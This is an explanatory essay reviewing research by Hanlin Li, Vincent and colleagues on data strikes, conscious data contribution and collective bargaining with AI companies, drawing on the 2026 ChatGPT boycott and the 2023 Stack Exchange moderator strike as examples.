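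CDC makes no sense against a technology that is harmful in itself, such as discriminatory facial recognition, because it would help a second company build the same thing. A data strike would at least work against the technology, though with diminishing returns. The paper suggests that regulation is probably the best route in such cases, and cites San Francisco's ban on police use of facial recognition.

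Data strikes against a huge number of firms would make AI worse for everybody. If conscious data contribution gave a huge number of firms everyone's data, their systems would be very accurate, but privacy would suffer worldwide.

### Moving between AI chatbots in protest

In early 2026 many people did switch AI services in protest. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, lost a Pentagon contract in a dispute over mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Hours later OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced its own Pentagon deal, with limits similar to those Anthropic had wanted, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). Sensor Tower (2026), a market research firm, reported that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% on 28 February from the day before.

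The boycott numbers are small next to ChatGPT's total audience. The QuitGPT boycott campaign claimed that more than 1.5 million people had taken action, but Farrant (2026) reported in *'Cancel ChatGPT'* that sharing boycott messages counted as action. By June, ChatGPT had a billion monthly app users, according to TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026). Even if everyone QuitGPT counted had left, they would equal about 0.15% of those users.

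It is also unclear how much of this was CDC. Under the data leverage framework that Vincent wrote with Li and three others, starting to use a rival's service counts as CDC if the person intends to produce useful data for it. But after the protest, in *A Short Guide to Data Strikes and Conscious Data Contribution* (2026), Vincent advised users to opt out of AI training by default, because they currently gain little from opting in and might want the leverage later. Someone who leaves ChatGPT for Claude and opts out is boycotting OpenAI without contributing data to Anthropic's training.

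Moving old conversations matches the simulation more closely. Anthropic made a tool for this available to free users on 2 March, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Adds Free Memory Feature and Import Tool to Lure ChatGPT Users* (2026). The user asks the old chatbot to list what it remembers about her and pastes the answer into Claude. This may make Claude more useful to her, but a short list of facts and preferences contains much less training data than years of chats.

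Google goes further by letting people upload a full ChatGPT or Claude history to its chatbot, Gemini, and it uses the imported chats to train its models, according to its help page *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*. The option is not available in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom, so it is missing where the GDPR gives people a right to move their data. Direct transfers between companies are still rare, according to *A turning point for AI portability* (2026) by DTI, an organisation that promotes data portability.

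There seem to be no public figures on how many protesters have moved their histories, or on whether the data improved anyone's model. Unlike Small Co, Anthropic and Google already train on enormous datasets, so an extra batch of ordinary chats would probably change little. In *A Short Guide to Data Strikes and Conscious Data Contribution*, Vincent accepts that the growth of training sets has weakened small groups in general, but he expects them to have more power in specialised fields, where a company may depend on a few experts both to supply data and to judge whether its model's answers are right.

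## What Hanlin Li contributed, and what a real strike showed

Li's CV (2025) lists neither simulation among her papers, and neither is a chapter of her doctoral dissertation. *Democratizing Power in Tech* (Li, 2022), the dissertation, includes a survey of protesters, a browser tool for boycotts and several studies of data labor. The 2021 paper acknowledges discussions with Li, Nicole Tilly and Stevie Chancellor, who all wrote the data leverage framework with Vincent and Hecht.

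Li mostly studies things that are assumed in the simulations, such as whether people would join a protest, what would stop them, and how much control they have over their data.

### A browser tool for boycotts

People who want to boycott a company have to remember all its brands and subsidiaries whenever they shop. In *Out of Site*, Li, Alarcon and colleagues (2018) built a browser extension that keeps track of them. Campaign organisers enter keywords and web addresses. GrabYourWallet, a campaign to put economic pressure on Donald Trump, targeted the clothing company G-III, so its list included "Calvin Klein" and "Tommy Hilfiger". The extension can hide matching results on Google and Amazon, grey them out, or interrupt a visit to the company's website. It also shows how many people have joined and how many visits they have avoided, because earlier research suggested that people keep going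 when they can see progress.

The researchers tested the extension for 18 days with 42 members of GrabYourWallet and an animal rights campaign, then tested an improved version for four weeks with 26 of them and 19 newcomers. The extension altered hundreds of pages and sent some visitors to competitors. But some participants exempted Amazon or found ways around the blocks, even though they supported the boycott and the extension automated most of it.

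In the Northwestern simulations, every protester withholds all their data. If real protesters make exceptions, a campaign of the same size will probably achieve less than the simulations predict, though this trial was too small to show how much less.

Li and colleagues also worried that others might misuse such a tool, for instance extremists boycotting minority-owned businesses. Early in the design they listed four likely misuses and looked for ways to make them harder. The data leverage framework later recommended the same precaution for software that supports data strikes.

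### How many people say they protest

In 2019 Li and Vincent, as equal contributors, published *How Do People Change Their Technology Use in Protest?* with Hecht and two researchers from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. They surveyed 463 adult internet users in the United States in 2017 and another 398 in early 2019. The second survey asked whether people had stopped or changed their use of five companies' products because they disapproved of the companies' values or actions. It also asked about their reasons, methods and difficulties.

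| Share protesting against | 2017 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 5% | 18% |
| Apple | 3% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 2% | 6% |
| Amazon | 2% | 6% |
| Google | 2% | 5% |
| At least one of the five | 9% | 30% |

Another 19% were not protesting in 2019 but were interested in doing so. The increase since 2017 is hard to interpret because the researchers used a different survey company and a broader definition in 2019. In 2017 people counted as protesting only if they had stopped using something or were using it much less, while in 2019 any change counted. Li and colleagues urge caution but think the increase is too large to come only from the change in method.

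The 2019 sample also underrepresented older people, who protested less. Only 10% of respondents were 60 or older, compared with 28% of American adults. A rough correction using the paper's age breakdown lowers the 30% to about 27%.

The most common reasons for protesting were that companies profited from users' data and threatened their privacy. Many people stopped using a company's products completely. Those who kept using them mostly turned to ad blockers, false information or private browsing. Protesters most often complained of losing touch with other people, while people who were interested in protesting but had not started most often said there was no alternative product.

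Li and colleagues connect their result to the 2019 simulation, which modelled strikes and boycotts by 30% of users, and conclude that protesters are probably already making companies' recommendations worse for everyone else. This goes too far, because their own 30% covers protests against any of five companies, and no single company faced more than 18%. Of the 73 people protesting against Facebook, 37 still used it, so about 9% of the sample had quit. An ad blocker may cost Facebook revenue, but it doesn't remove a user's posts and likes from the training data. In the simulation with the larger dataset, a 30% strike barely affected anyone except the strikers.

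Even people who quit may leave their data behind. The data leverage framework cites a study of people who left the dating app Grindr. In that study, only a minority of those who deleted the app tried to close their accounts or remove their data. The 2019 simulation assumed that a boycott removes the boycotters' data, which seems unlikely unless organisers tell people how to remove it.

The survey is better evidence of how many people an organiser could approach than of how many would take part, because its respondents acted for their own reasons and at different times, and nobody checked their answers against their behaviour.

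### Comparing the ways to use data as leverage

In 2021 Vincent, Li, Tilly, Chancellor and Hecht put the two simulated tactics, data strikes and conscious data contribution (CDC), into a wider framework of "data levers", which are actions that use a company's dependence on data to influence it. The third lever is data poisoning, which means deliberately supplying misleading data. The authors consider it the hardest of the three to take part in and the most legally risky.

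They compared the levers by reviewing earlier research, so the ratings are their judgement and do not come from a new experiment.

| | Data strike | CDC |
|---|---|---|
| Barriers to joining | Moderate: strikers get a worse service | Lower: people can go on using the first company |
| Legal and ethical problems | Lower: deletion needs legal support, and the technology may be useful to others | Moderate: it may improve a harmful technology or reveal other people's data |
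| A small group | Has a small effect | Can have a large effect |
| A large group | Can have a huge effect | Adds less with each new member |

The framework also separates strikes that withhold new data from strikes that delete old data. Unlike deletion, withholding requires almost no legal support. For example, a Facebook user can withhold data by ignoring sponsored posts while still messaging her family.

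The framework's assessment of CDC relies partly on the 2021 simulation, but it also covers a practical problem that the simulation left out. Ratings of the same restaurant or hotel can differ a lot between websites, so moving them from one service to another might make the second service's recommendations worse. In the simulation, both companies' data came from the same dataset, so they were compatible. A real competitor might need software to convert the donated data, and a small donation could have less effect than in the simulation.

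Many companies use public data such as Wikipedia's text to train their systems, so withholding contributions from Wikipedia would harm its readers and small organisations as well as the intended target. Adding to Wikipedia helps everyone in principle, but the companies that can afford to train the largest models may gain the most. The authors suggest that research on smaller and more efficient models could reduce this advantage.

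### Whether people know they are producing data

People cannot withhold data if they don't know they are producing it. This is one of the main points that Li, Vincent and colleagues added to the framework in *The Dimensions of Data Labor* (2023). They describe six dimensions along which data labor varies: legibility, end-use awareness, collaboration requirement, openness, replaceability and livelihood overlap.

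Legibility means whether people know that a company is capturing their work. Someone who rates a restaurant on Yelp can see that she is giving the company data, but someone who picks out the traffic lights in a reCAPTCHA test, which websites use to keep out bots, may not realise that she is labelling images. The same activity can be legible to one person and not to another. The film ratings in the 2019 simulation are easy to recognise as data, but organisers of a strike that withheld clicks or viewing times would first have to explain to people what the company records.

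Li and colleagues also distinguish "power-to", people's ability to decide what happens to their own data, from "power-over", their ability to influence a company. A data strike requires power-to, and it achieves power-over only if enough people join. Knowledge alone provides neither. For example, paid online workers sometimes complete tasks they know invade their privacy, because they need the money.

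The paper uses the six dimensions to classify cases and does not test whether they predict which protests succeed. But the dimensions help explain why moderators are a promising group to organise. Moderators know what they do for a platform, and they already have to work together. In earlier research, Li and colleagues estimated that volunteer moderators' work on Reddit was worth at least $3.4 million in 2020.

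### The Stack Exchange strike

Moderators on Stack Exchange led the real strike that Li later studied. Stack Exchange is a network of 173 question-and-answer websites, the largest of which is Stack Overflow, for programmers. Volunteers write the questions and answers, vote on them and do most of the moderation. Users earn more moderation powers as their reputation grows, and each community elects a few moderators with wider authority.

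In June 2023 many of these volunteers stopped work. Wu, Ajmani, Nathan TeBlunthuis and Li analysed 2,070 messages from the network's policy forum and interviewed 14 current and former users, moderators and employees for *AI Didn't Start the Fire* (2025).

The immediate cause was a dispute over AI-generated answers. After ChatGPT appeared, newcomers began posting such answers to gain reputation points, often without checking them. Moderators banned the answers and suspended people who posted them. On 29 May 2023 the company privately told moderators to stop, and the next day it published a policy that differed from its private instructions. Moderators felt the company was blaming them for relying on faulty AI detectors, but they said they mostly judged quality themselves.

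The company also stopped releasing its "data dump", a regular public archive of everything on the sites, and planned to charge for its API, which other software uses to retrieve the data. Many contributors had worked without pay because they wanted the knowledge to be free. Volunteers elsewhere used the archive to build offline copies for prisoners and people in places such as Antarctica. Contributors also objected that AI companies used their answers without giving the credit that the sites' licence requires.

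Wu and colleagues argue that these disputes led to a strike because the volunteers had already lost trust in the company. In 2019 it had removed a well-known moderator, Monica, without warning, and several others resigned in protest. Interviewees also described vague announcements, neglected moderation tools and decisions made without consultation. One former moderator thought the same AI problem would not have caused a strike in 2015.

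This explanation is plausible, but it relies largely on what people remembered one to two years later. The researchers contacted 195 people and interviewed 14, nearly all of whom had been active for at least five years. Newer users may have cared less about the events of 2019 and more about AI.

### How the strikers organised

A small group of moderators began planning in a private Discord chat and later elected representatives to negotiate with the company. On 5 June they and other community members launched a public petition, and they used a website, an open Discord group and the network's own policy forum to ask ordinary users to join. One interviewee learned about the 2019 dispute only through these posts and decided to support the strike partly because of it.

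Moderators stopped moderating, while other users stopped asking, answering and voting. Spam and unreviewed posts soon piled up, especially on Stack Overflow. A moderator told the researchers that a small site could manage without moderators for five days but that Stack Overflow's queues would fill up immediately. A few people in the right positions could therefore do more damage than many more occasional users.

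The 2019 simulation also found that the most active raters did more damage than the amount of data they withdrew would suggest. But it measured how much worse a model became after retraining, whereas the harm on Stack Exchange came from work left undone, which users and the company could see within days. The strikers didn't need to delete anything or wait for anyone to retrain a model. Their existing answers stayed online, and they wanted the archive to remain available to everyone, which would include AI companies.

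This makes it only partly a data strike. The strikers withheld new data as well as their moderation, but they were partly protesting against a restriction on data. According to one former moderator, many people accepted that the company might charge commercial users but objected to its cutting off researchers and others who might use the data in future.

### What the strikers won and what lasted

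The strike led the company to negotiate and ended with an agreement that gave the community a larger role in decisions. Wu and colleagues say the company formally agreed to take community feedback into account in future changes. This is a real concession, but it is weaker than a right to refuse changes. The researchers recommend going further, for example by giving a community representative on a platform's board a veto over changes to moderation policy.

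Several contributors still distrusted the company afterwards. Some copied the data dump and shared it through torrents, which distribute files across many computers, so that the company could not remove the archive. Others contributed less or left.

The best-known alternative was Codidact, a similar site run by a non-profit. Some people had moved there after the 2019 dispute, and some who had used both sites left Stack Exchange completely in 2023. Codidact gave users more say, but it depended on volunteers in different time zones, and one interviewee found its interface outdated. One commenter stayed with Stack Exchange because no other site had as many people giving carefully edited answers. Another participant, who had helped to set up an alternative, said that communities fragment rather than migrate.

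Moving to a competitor in protest resembles conscious data contribution, but Codidact lacked people more than data. Stack Exchange allowed people to transfer content, and Codidact chose not to import much of it because it had too few volunteers to handle the work. In the 2021 simulation, a small company improves as soon as it receives data, but a question-and-answer site that imports an archive still needs people to answer new questions.

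According to *AI Didn't Start the Fire*, the Community Data Science Collective's short summary of the study, generative AI is the main reason new content on Stack Overflow has since fallen to about the level of 2008, when the site started. The strikers gained a say in how the company runs the network, but fewer people now use Stack Overflow, where the strikers had the most leverage.

Wu and colleagues did not count the strikers or measure how much the site deteriorated, so the case is not a test of the simulations' estimates of how many people a strike needs. It does show that an organised group can win concessions without making any model less accurate. It also suggests that organisers should consider who does the essential work as well as how many people they can recruit.

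### Bargaining with AI companies

Li's recent work extends beyond disputes between users and a single platform. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) argues that journalists, researchers, artists and other producers of information should negotiate with AI companies as groups. Matthew Prewitt works at RadicalxChange, a California organisation.

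Their argument starts from the cost of copying information, which is almost zero. A competitive market pushes the price of a product towards the cost of making one more copy, so people can earn a living from information only if something limits copying or someone pays for the work in another way. Copyright, secrecy and public funding have all helped, and so has the difficulty of finding and understanding what other people have published.

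AI reduces that difficulty because it can extract useful ideas from huge amounts of text, including ideas that copyright does not protect. The authors expect most of the gains to go to organisations with enough capital to act on what they learn. Producers would then have less reason to publish and more reason to keep their work secret, so AI companies would eventually have poorer data too. In the extreme case, a few companies or even one might control most of the economy's information and capital.

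To prevent this, producers would give a trusted organisation the right to negotiate for them. It could ask for payment, limits on how companies use the data, or reports on that use. Members would also try to block companies from collecting the same material without permission. Researchers could help by estimating how much particular data improve a model, so that negotiators would know whether an offer was fair.

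The authors consider two alternatives. Governments could regulate AI companies directly, but the companies have political influence, rules are slow to change, and countries would have to coordinate. Developers could also release open models that anyone can use. This would spread power only if open models kept up with the best private ones, and even then people with more capital could make more money from them.

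These are fair criticisms of relying on either approach alone, but Vincent and colleagues' proposal also needs government help. Competitors who agree on prices may break antitrust law, and fear of this could stop producers from organising. They therefore want regulators to state that such groups of producers are legal.

A group also has little bargaining power if an AI company can do without its data. In the experiments with sites that block crawlers, leaving out their text made almost no difference to a model's general abilities. The paper proposes organising whole sectors, such as journalism or medicine, and forming groups around data that companies do not yet have, such as detailed health records. A group that covered a whole sector would be harder to replace, but it would also look more like a cartel, and could charge prices that large AI companies could afford and start-ups could not.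 The paper acknowledges the risk of "labor cartel" conditions and suggests that some groups might offer their data freely to everyone except the market leaders.

The proposal also conflicts with what many Stack Exchange strikers wanted. Vincent and colleagues warn that making all information public could mostly benefit the richest companies, whereas the strikers were defending a public archive. Wu and colleagues suggest that a platform could compromise by keeping its archive free and charging businesses for faster access, much as Wikimedia sells companies a version of Wikipedia's content designed for AI. The revenue could pay for better moderation tools, but an AI company that can download the whole archive for free has little reason to accept other conditions.
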